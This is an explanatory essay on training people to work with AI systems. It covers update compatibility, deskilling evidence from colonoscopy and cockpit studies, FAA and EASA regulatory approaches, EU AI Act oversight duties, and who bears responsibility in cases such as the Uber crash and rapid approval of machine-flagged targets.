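Air forces have to train pilots and software at the same time, because the two are new to each other. Airforce Technology reports that a pilot in an F-35 parked at Edwards Air Force Base in California used a tablet to command an MQ-20 drone in flight for three and a half hours. The drone stood in for a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the kind that Search supervised. The demonstration showed that the commands reached the drone, but it didn't test whether a pilot could give them while flying and fighting.

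The Air Force now plans more flights to develop tactics and procedures for such teams. In 2025 it also set up an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews work out how to use the aircraft before it enters service. Instructors can't write a detailed syllabus until the roles are settled, so for now crews are learning the job while helping to define it.

Anania, a research psychologist at a US Navy training centre, suggests that the syllabus might need synthetic crew members for people to practise with, uncrewed teammates designed to help trainees calibrate their trust, and aids for deciding which tasks to hand over. An instructor could make a simulated drone fail far more often than a real one, and choose how it fails. But the simulated drone would have to run the same software as the real one, or pilots would get used to behaviour that differs from that of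 the aircraft they will fly with.

RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for US Army Futures Command of the difficulties in pairing soldiers with AI, observes that soldiers in the best small units recognise one another in the dark by silhouette and gait, and that the best staffs gradually learn their commander's style and needs. Such familiarity takes months to build and depends on the partner staying much the same. RAND expects the Army to learn from civilian uses of AI, but with substantial adaptation for military settings.

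### When an update changes the partner

A software update can improve a machine and make the team worse. Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, explain this by asking how much of what the old version got right the new version still gets right:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Suppose a diagnostic program correctly diagnoses 850 of 1,000 patients. A doctor has learned to recognise the kinds of patients it misdiagnoses, so she diagnoses the other 150 herself and is right about 80 per cent of them, or 120. Together they correctly diagnose 970 patients.

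An update then raises the program's score to 900. It corrects 110 of the old mistakes but misdiagnoses 60 of the 850 patients the old version got right, so compatibility is 790/850, or about 93 per cent. If the doctor keeps her old habits, she still accepts the program's answers for those 850 patients, of which 790 are now right, and still gets 120 of the others right herself. The total falls from 970 to 910, even though the program is more accurate. If she learned where the new version fails, the total would rise to 980.

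The doctor in this example loses so much because she knew the old version well. Someone who had always accepted the machine's answers would have gained from the update. An experienced crew may therefore need retraining more than a new one does, and managers who schedule courses mainly for new staff can easily overlook this.

Bansal and colleagues propose that developers penalise new mistakes more heavily than old ones when training the next version. This protects what users have learned, but it can make the program less accurate overall than it could have been. Developers can also run both versions on past cases and list the cases that only the old one got right. A hospital could use this list for a short drill on the day of the update. Without a drill, a doctor in the example would have to see about 49 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the new mistakes, and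 she would learn from it only if she heard the outcome. CSET recommends keeping designs consistent across upgrades and explaining any departure to existing users.

Updates can also erase what the machine has learned. If engineers reset the drilling robot's *T* and *R* when they install new software, the robot goes back to its starting plan, while its partner still expects it to drill each screw immediately. The reset is easy to prevent, but also easy to miss if everyone thinks of those numbers as temporary data rather than as part of the team's training.

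### What each view would rehearse

A training programme based on the tool view would concentrate on the operator. The emergency doctor would practise with the version of the program she uses at work, and the instructor would make each of its functions fail in turn. She would practise finding missing readings on the screen, cancelling a drafted order and working with the program switched off. The instructor would score her on how much of the program's correct advice she accepted and how much of its wrong advice she rejected. Anything the exercise revealed about the program would go to its engineers, who might change it for every hospital in a later version.

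If the hospital took the teammate view, it would train the doctor, the nurse and the program as a crew. Before delivering the program, its developers would have trained it with varied partners and tested it with doctors it had never worked with. In the exercises, the program would practise interrupting at a useful moment, repeating a warning the doctor had dismissed and handing over a task when it reached its limits. The instructor would count how often someone had to ask for information that another member already had, as the researchers did with the simulated aircraft crew. As in crew resource management, the nurse would practise challenging mistaken colleagues, including the program.

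Both programmes would need to include surprises, because passing drills was not enough to prepare the Patriot crews. Once people understood how the machine fails, both programmes could also increase the pressure gradually, as in stress exposure training.

The two versions would differ most in what happens to the program afterwards. In the teammate version, it might learn from the exercise that this doctor likes to see the blood pressure before a diagnosis, and show them in that order. A colleague who took over at night would be working with a program trained to suit someone else. Nikolaidis and Shah would have the robot adapt again to each new partner. A hospital with thirty doctors on the rota would have to give each of them time to train with the program, or turn the adaptation off.

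## Whether working with machines erodes the skill to do without them

A doctor trained to work with a diagnostic program still needs her own skill when the program is down and whenever she checks its answers. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational strategies for clinical supervision of artificial intelligence use*, distinguish three ways AI could leave her without that skill. *Deskilling* is losing a skill, *never-skilling* is failing to acquire it, and *mis-skilling* is learning the machine's errors or biases as if they were correct.

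In the emergency department, a senior doctor who lets the program read every electrocardiogram may slowly get worse at reading them. A trainee who has always had the program's reading may never learn how. If the program wrongly classifies back pain in young patients as harmless, a trainee may learn the same error and keep making it after the hospital replaces the program.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

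The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for growths in the large bowel. Growths called adenomas can turn into cancer, so clinics judge doctors partly by their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. The clinics were in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost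 28 years' experience.

Before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, when working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

The trial randomised which days had AI but not when AI was introduced, and other things changed at about the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that busier doctors may have been tired or rushed. The study has no record of how long the doctors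 spent looking, which would have helped to separate haste from lost skill. The mix of patients may also have changed in ways that age and sex don't capture, since the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.

The fall was also very uneven. Among the 14 male doctors, the detection rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, while among the five female doctors it fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The women did about a quarter of the later unassisted examinations but accounted for about two thirds of the shortfall in detections. Rates also fell most at clinics where they had been high beforehand. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which a few unusually good months are followed by ordinary ones.

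Another objection, that two other measures didn't fall significantly, is weaker than it sounds, though *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats it. The average number of adenomas found per examination dropped by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which was just short of statistical significance. Advanced adenomas were so rare that a drop of almost half could have gone undetected.

If the AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because nearly half of the examinations in the second period were still unassisted. Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. In an eye-tracking experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen may keep waiting when they work without it.

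Budzyń and colleagues have since described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than conclusions, and *Augmentation or erosion?* treats it as a signal that needs to be confirmed.

### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted how many of the 5,013 colonoscopies led the doctors to find a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

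| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before, and after adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors hadn't significantly improved either.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right if the effect is temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. A temporary effect would fit a change of habit better than a lost skill. But the AI made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegians even while it was on, and doctors who took little notice of it had little chance to become dependent on it. The inexperienced doctors also gained well over a year of experience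 between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some harm. Three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found that doctors' unassisted detection did not decline after they began using AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". The study has the same weakness, since three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. Colonoscopy research therefore offers one contested sign of deskilling and two results against it, but none of the three studies can rule out a modest effect.

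### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each, most of those hours in aircraft with a computer that manages navigation. The researchers took away different parts of the automation and counted errors large enough to matter in a real flight.

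| Skill | Task without the automation | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hand control | Keep to the assigned course while arriving | 1 of 48 |
| Hand control | Keep to the assigned speed while arriving | 7 of 48 |
| Tracking position | Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Tracking position | Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Diagnosing faults | Hold altitude when one altimeter is wrong | 12 of 16 |

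The pilots' hand skills were somewhat rusty but mostly intact, although only two of the 16 ever practised with all the automatic guidance off. When they flew arrivals by hand, they did not make significantly more errors in course, speed or altitude than with the autopilot on. Their navigation was much worse. Almost all of them could still tune in the radio beacons that the computer had replaced, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Only one of the 16 got through the exercise without a significant navigation error.

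The pilots nearly always noticed when an instrument malfunctioned, but often failed to work out what was wrong. Five didn't compare the faulty altimeter with the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

The experiment can't prove that automation took these skills away, because nobody had tested the same pilots earlier in their careers. The co-pilot had also been told not to volunteer help, so a real crew might have caught some of the errors. But the pattern matches a 1971 study of pilots who stopped flying for four months. Those pilots kept their hand skills, but their memory for procedures and ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated.

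About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Following what the computer does may therefore preserve a skill, but pilots who were already weak at navigation may have found the computer harder to follow.

These results are worrying for the emergency doctor because her program takes over the thinking and leaves her the manual work. She will probably still be able to put in a drip after ten years with it. A program designed as a teammate could put more of her skill at risk than one she consults as a tool, because it would watch for bleeding without being asked and so take over the kind of tracking that the pilots did badly.

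### People who are still learning

A hospital can notice deskilling by comparing a doctor's current work with her past record. A trainee who never acquired the skill has no such record, and she may seem as skilled as anyone while using the program. A review by Natali (2025) describes how trainees could fail to acquire a skill. They build judgement by working through increasingly hard cases under supervision, and if a machine keeps supplying the answer, they miss the struggle they would have learned from.

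Experiments outside medicine support this worry. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had solved fraction problems with AI did worse than a control group once the AI was taken away, and gave up on more problems. According to *Brainrot* (2026), Shen and Tamkin found in a study of 52 people that novice programmers with access to AI understood less of what they had worked on and were worse at finding bugs, especially if they had used the AI passively.

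The design of the machine seems to matter. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better than a control group in mathematics practice but worse in a later test without the AI. A version that guided students step by step largely removed the harm.

These experiments mostly measured learning over a short time, and nobody's career depended on the result. There is little direct evidence about doctors in training, and Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, notes that studies showing cause and effect are still lacking. The existing evidence is fairly reassuring. The inexperienced Norwegians did no worse after losing the AI, and Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial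 endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in their later work, though they studied only six doctors. The AI used in colonoscopy may interfere less with learning than a chatbot that names the disease, because it marks where to look on the screen and the trainee still has to see the growth for herself.

Mis-skilling has the least evidence of the three. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical cases. Those students could have learned an error, but the study doesn't show that they later repeated it. Researchers could test this by giving trainees similar cases a month later without the model. Mis-skilling would do serious harm, because a doctor who has learned the model's mistakes can't catch them.

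### Remedies

The obvious remedy is regular work with the machine switched off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, recommend scheduling it, and *AI as Teammate* (2026) calls restoring lost practice the most straightforward cure for deskilling, at least in principle. No trial appears to have tested this remedy with doctors who use AI. The Polish study is slight evidence against it, since those doctors had plenty of days without AI and their detection rate still fell. If the cause was a habit of waiting for the machine, they may have needed feedback on how their searching had changed as well as time without AI.

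Practising without AI on real patients may also mean worse care for them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a colonoscopy trial in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. At those rates, doctors who switched it off would find adenomas in about 14 fewer of every 100 patients. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites another trial that found no benefit from AI, and if that is right, patients would lose nothing when doctors practise without it.

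Simulators avoid this problem, and Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based ones can help maintain thinking skills like navigation. But in their own study, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training handled the faults no better than the others. The researchers suspect the training covered only a few familiar failures. A hospital that ran the same "program down" drill every year might get equally little from it.

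A doctor who decides before seeing the machine's answer would practise on every patient and still have the machine's help. Deciding first can also guard against over-reliance. Some indirect evidence suggests it would help preserve her skill. In the logic-puzzle experiment *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse after it was withdrawn, though they may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with. The researchers think the effect depends on how much people keep thinking for themselves while they have help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback meant to make people think about when to hand work to an AI. People who received it did about as well on a later unaided test as people who had never had AI, but no better. Nobody seems to have tested whether deciding first preserves a doctor's skill over months or years. It would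 also do little to prevent mis-skilling if the program's answer were the only feedback she got.

A hospital has to check whether the remedy it chooses works. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend recording performance with and without AI separately, but a clinic would need about 820 unassisted examinations before and another 820 after to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. One doctor's decline would be almost impossible to detect this way, so simulated cases with known answers would be a better test of individuals.

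### When a skill can be allowed to go

Van de Sande and colleagues call it *skill reallocation* when a machine reliably takes over a task and people turn their attention to others. Few people mind, for example, that engineers have become slower at long division. The researchers think reallocation becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the machine is absent or misleading.

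Suppose a doctor is right in a share *s* of cases before she has a machine, and in a share *m* with it. Her unaided accuracy then falls to *t*, and the machine is available for a share *u* of cases. She does better overall than she did before if:

*u*(*m* − *s*) > (1 − *u*)(*s* − *t*)

If the machine adds 10 percentage points and her own skill falls by 6, she performs better overall as long as the machine is available more than 37.5 per cent of the time. If it is available 99 per cent of the time, an error during an outage would have to be 165 times as harmful as an ordinary one to cancel the gain. That is very unlikely for a missed growth in the bowel. It is easier to imagine in a cockpit, where the automation may hand over control in the middle of an emergency.

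Doctors in the Polish clinics found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations when using AI, no improvement on the 28.4 per cent they found before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues point out that a loss of skill could affect trials of AI in general. If doctors in a trial use AI for some patients and work less well without it for the rest, the comparison will make the AI look better than it is.

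The formula also treats *m* as fixed, but when the doctor checks the machine, *m* depends on her skill too. As she gets worse at reading electrocardiograms, she catches fewer of the program's mistakes, and their joint accuracy falls even if the program never goes down. A hospital can have both the machine and the skill if it pays for practice, so it should compare the cost of that practice with the harm it would prevent.

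Samir Grover, a physician, thinks medical schools will have to decide which skills to let go, which to keep at a safe minimum and which new ones to teach for overseeing AI. An emergency department could probably let its doctors forget how to calculate a drug dose by hand, as long as they could still recognise an absurd dose and had a second calculator within reach. But doctors still need to know how to read an electrocardiogram so they can judge whether a program has read it correctly.

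## Who answers for a joint decision

Suppose the diagnostic program warns of a torn aorta, the emergency doctor sends the patient for a scan, and he dies of a heart attack during the delay. The doctor ordered the scan, a company built the program, and the hospital chose how readily it would warn. *Legal responsibility* determines which of them must pay compensation or face punishment, while *moral responsibility* determines who deserves blame. Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame only if she had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what was at stake.

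A company can be legally responsible without deserving blame. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defect even if nobody was careless. The doctor may be blameless too, because even though the patient died, she made the right decision if scanning after every warning saves more patients than it kills.

Blaming one party also doesn't have to reduce the blame on another. A careless doctor and a careless manufacturer can both be fully to blame for the same death, although a court may still have to split the damages between them. Wiles and colleagues didn't allow for this when they asked managers to divide 100 points of accountability, because any points the managers gave the AI had to come from somebody else.

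In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the opposite problem, a *responsibility gap*. If a machine learns its behaviour, its makers may be unable to predict it and its operators may be unable to control it, so nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. Regulators can prevent a legal gap by deciding in advance who will answer for the machine. The American and European aviation regulators have both begun to do this, but they describe the machine in very different terms.

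### The FAA's rule against personification

In July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. One of the roadmap's principles is to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human".

The FAA's first reason is that personifying a machine blurs the division between people's duties and the machine's functions, because it suggests that the machine could be responsible for something. When automation takes over work that people used to do, responsibility for that work moves from the operator to the system's designer, who therefore has to specify which duties belong to people and which functions belong to the machine. In the FAA's view, AI is accountable for nothing, however much control it has over the flight. Its designer and maintainer are accountable unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere.

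The second reason is that a machine doing a person's job doesn't fail the way a person would, and pilots need to know how their automation works and how it malfunctions. A tired co-pilot may slow down and miss radio calls, which gives the captain some warning. An AI with a faulty sensor may answer as quickly and fluently as ever, so a captain who thinks of it as a colleague will look for the wrong signs.

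The FAA concludes that AI can do an autopilot's work and affect the crew's duties, but it can't be a copilot or part of crew resource management. The FAA also avoids writing about trust in AI.

The argument about failure is convincing, and it applies to any machine that people might mistake for a person. The argument about responsibility is incomplete, because plain language alone doesn't make duties clear. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software left it out of the pilots' manual, even though nobody had presented it as a colleague. Crews also have to practise challenging a machine's advice, whether or not their airline calls this crew resource management.

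A machine can have authority without being accountable. When a collision-avoidance system and an air traffic controller give conflicting instructions, pilots must follow the system, but people still have to answer for its instruction if it is wrong. The FAA notes that engineers used machine learning to develop the risk models in the newest collision-avoidance standard, ACAS X.

The roadmap is a plan and has no legal force. The FAA intended to update it periodically but doesn't appear to have published a second version. Meanwhile, the agency agrees on safety criteria with manufacturers one project at a time.

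### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by its relationship with the person using it. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) describes four levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide |
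| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

EASA's guidance on Level 2 (2024) adopted the term "human-AI teaming", which the FAA's principle would rule out. The guidance divides the level in two. At Level 2A, *cooperation*, the AI helps a person achieve their own goal. It follows a division of tasks the designers fixed beforehand and reports what it is doing. At Level 2B, *collaboration*, the person and the AI work towards a shared goal, share an understanding of the situation and can change who does what as they go. Communication is essential at Level 2B but not at 2A.

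Suppose a storm closes the airport ahead. In cooperation, the pilot orders a diversion, and the AI selects a route, flies it and reports each change. In collaboration, the AI might point out that the pilot's preferred airport has a short runway, suggest a different airport and offer to handle the radio while the pilot studies the weather. EASA's example of collaboration is an imagined assistant called Proxima, which shares tasks and goals with a pilot and adjusts its help to what the pilot is doing.

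EASA hasn't finished its rules for such systems. It took comments on its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers machines that assist people or cooperate with them. As of 10 September, the agency had not published its responses to the comments, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

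A second proposal is meant to apply these standards to each area of aviation. Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that EASA planned to publish the proposal in 2026, but it had not appeared by the time of Ryan's article. EASA (2026) has also drafted guidance for Level 3, where the person may be far away or absent, and took comments on it until 12 August.

### How far the regulators differ

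For many machines, the FAA and EASA differ mainly in wording. FOR-DEC AI, for example, helps a flight crew organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says "the pilot remains the decision-maker". The FAA would presumably call it a tool, while EASA would probably put it at Level 1. Both would want evidence that it works and that the crew understands its limits. A Level 2A system also resembles advanced automation that the FAA already oversees, because its designers fix the division of work.

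Level 2B is harder to reconcile with the FAA's principle. The FAA wants pilots to understand that AI isn't "another human with whom they can reason or negotiate", but collaboration involves something close to negotiation. If the assistant and the pilot can exchange tasks during an emergency, the pilot may think the assistant is monitoring the fuel when the assistant has that task assigned to the pilot. The FAA requires designers to specify who does what, so designers would need at least a rule for every exchange and a display of its result. That display would also help a European crew. The disagreement may therefore be about how much flexibility each regulator will approve, and neither has had to decide that in a final rule.

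The FAA's position on learning could restrict AI teammates more than its position on language does. The agency distinguishes AI that stays fixed once in service from AI that keeps learning. Each new version of a fixed system needs its own safety assurance. The FAA gives lower priority to developing assurance methods for systems that learn in service, and in 2024 it expected that work to remain at an early research stage for more than three years. A cockpit assistant that adapted permanently to each pilot would therefore be difficult to approve in the United States, even if its maker called it a tool.

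EASA puts more emphasis than the FAA on whether the person can really do the job assigned to her. It warns that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic when things go wrong. The FAA handles such questions through its existing rules on human factors and automation. EASA also lists "who remains responsible" under advanced automation as a question for regulators to ask, while the FAA holds the designer and maintainer responsible by default.

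### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, has its own rules on oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design *high-risk* AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As adopted in 2024, it requires that overseers be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
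- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

A stop button on an infusion pump that maintains a patient's blood pressure could kill the patient if it cut off the drug. A safe stop might instead keep giving the drug at the last dose and call the anaesthetist.

The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is unusual because it recognises in law that a human check can fail. But awareness is a weak remedy. Flawed advice still misled the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial. A provider could satisfy the wording with an on-screen warning that doesn't make anyone better at catching mistakes.

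Article 26 also requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum time for checking a recommendation, so a hospital might have to treat time as part of that support.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The 2028 date would probably apply to the doctor's diagnostic program.

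Even then, many programs will be exempt. A company that has sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, provided it doesn't change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The new law also no longer requires organisations to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures that support their learning.

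Article 14 doesn't apply directly to aircraft. The EU instead requires its aviation rules to take the Act's requirements into account, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first attempt to do this. The requirement concerns AI that counts as a *safety component*. The EU has narrowed the definition of that term, which now depends partly on the purpose the provider declares and excludes systems meant solely for user assistance or convenience. A manufacturer might therefore have a legal reason to describe a cockpit system as an assistant, though EASA could still regulate it under its other powers. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, so Article 14 doesn't protect an officer who approves targets.

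### The moral crumple zone

A rule that puts a person in charge of a machine can also expose that person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes cases in which people blame an operator who had only limited control over an automated system. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

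The death of Elaine Herzberg is a test of the idea. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded her earlier movements each time the classification changed, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own software was driving. It had programmed the software to wait a second after detecting an emergency, to prevent needless hard braking. Uber was relying on the operator to handle such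 cases, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

The investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least brake. They also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had assessed the risks inadequately, seldom checked recordings of its operators and done too little about their tendency to grow complacent. Some months earlier, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

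Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

Elish's idea fits only part of this case. The operator had a working brake and probably enough time to use it, so she wasn't a helpless scapegoat. But only she was prosecuted, although Uber had chosen the software's delay, the single operator and the weak supervision. Uber had also asked her to watch for a rare failure, which Hawley thinks people do very poorly. That doesn't excuse watching television, but it makes some inattention predictable, so a company should plan for it.

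The case also shows why it matters which kind of responsibility people mean. The company paid, the operator received a criminal sentence, and the investigators criticised both. Someone who looked only at the criminal case would conclude that the operator took all the blame.

### Approval in a few seconds

The Uber operator had control that she failed to use, but some people who approve a machine's proposals may have too little time to exercise any. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published an account of Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Their account relied on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. The sources said that the check was often only to make sure the target was a man, although they knew that about a tenth of the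 system's identifications were wrong.

At 20 seconds each, an officer could approve 100 targets in about 33 minutes, and about ten of them would be wrong. Checking that the target is a man would catch only the women among those ten. If the account is accurate, the officer's approval attached a person's name to the decision but added almost no protection against mistakes.

The Israeli military disputed the account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The dispute is about what the officers did, so a written rule requiring human approval can't settle it. Records of how long each review took, what material the officer opened and how often he refused approval would be much better evidence.

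Doctors can also approve a machine's output without examining it. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged the claims by comparing patients' diagnoses with lists of accepted tests and procedures. Cigna disputed the report. These decisions were about payment, and the software was far simpler than the doctor's diagnostic program, but a physician's signature normally suggests that a physician has considered the case.

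### When it is fair to hold a person responsible

A person who approves a machine's proposal needs enough time to check it. If measuring blood pressure in both arms takes a minute, the emergency doctor needs at least that minute before anyone can blame her for not having the result. The hospital also has to account for her other patients. If she takes two minutes to check each of 30 warnings in a shift, that adds up to an hour, which she has only if somebody else does the work she would otherwise have done.

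She needs information about the machine as well as the patient. If managers had made the program slower to warn and hadn't told her, they would be answerable for the setting, and it would be unfair to blame her for reading too much into the lack of a warning. The officer in the Patriot case may similarly not have known that his order to ready the launchers would fire a missile. Ignorance is less of an excuse if the person could easily have found out, for example by reading a notice the hospital sent to all its doctors.

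A doctor's skill is partly the hospital's responsibility and partly her own. A hospital that lets a program read every electrocardiogram for ten years, and never gives its doctors time to practise, can't reasonably expect them to catch the program's mistakes. But a doctor who knows she is out of practice should say so before she agrees to check the program's readings.

A hospital can easily give doctors the formal power to reject a program's recommendations but remove that power in practice. Suppose accepting a recommendation takes one click, while rejecting it takes a form and a supervisor's signature. Suppose the hospital also disciplines doctors who wrongly reject the program's advice but never those who wrongly accept it. A doctor who thinks the program is probably wrong then has a good reason to accept its answer anyway. To give her a real choice, the hospital would have to make rejecting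 a recommendation nearly as quick as accepting it, and judge either decision by what she knew at the time.

Hospitals can test whether these conditions exist. If a program is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and its overseers accept 1,000 recommendations in a row, they have probably accepted about 50 errors. Managers should find out which condition is missing before they blame the staff. They could plant known errors in simulated cases, record how long people spend on each case, and ask anyone who noticed an error but accepted it why they did so.

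A person can also give up her own chance to act, as the Uber operator did when she looked at her phone. Her employer may still be at fault for failing to supervise her, but she can't fairly claim that she never had that chance.

Some emergencies leave no time for a meaningful check, however well the hospital trains its staff. For those cases, the hospital should decide beforehand what happens after a warning, and its managers should answer for that rule. The doctor would be responsible for following the rule competently and for departing from it when she could see that it didn't fit the patient. Signing the order wouldn't make her responsible for a choice she had no time to make.
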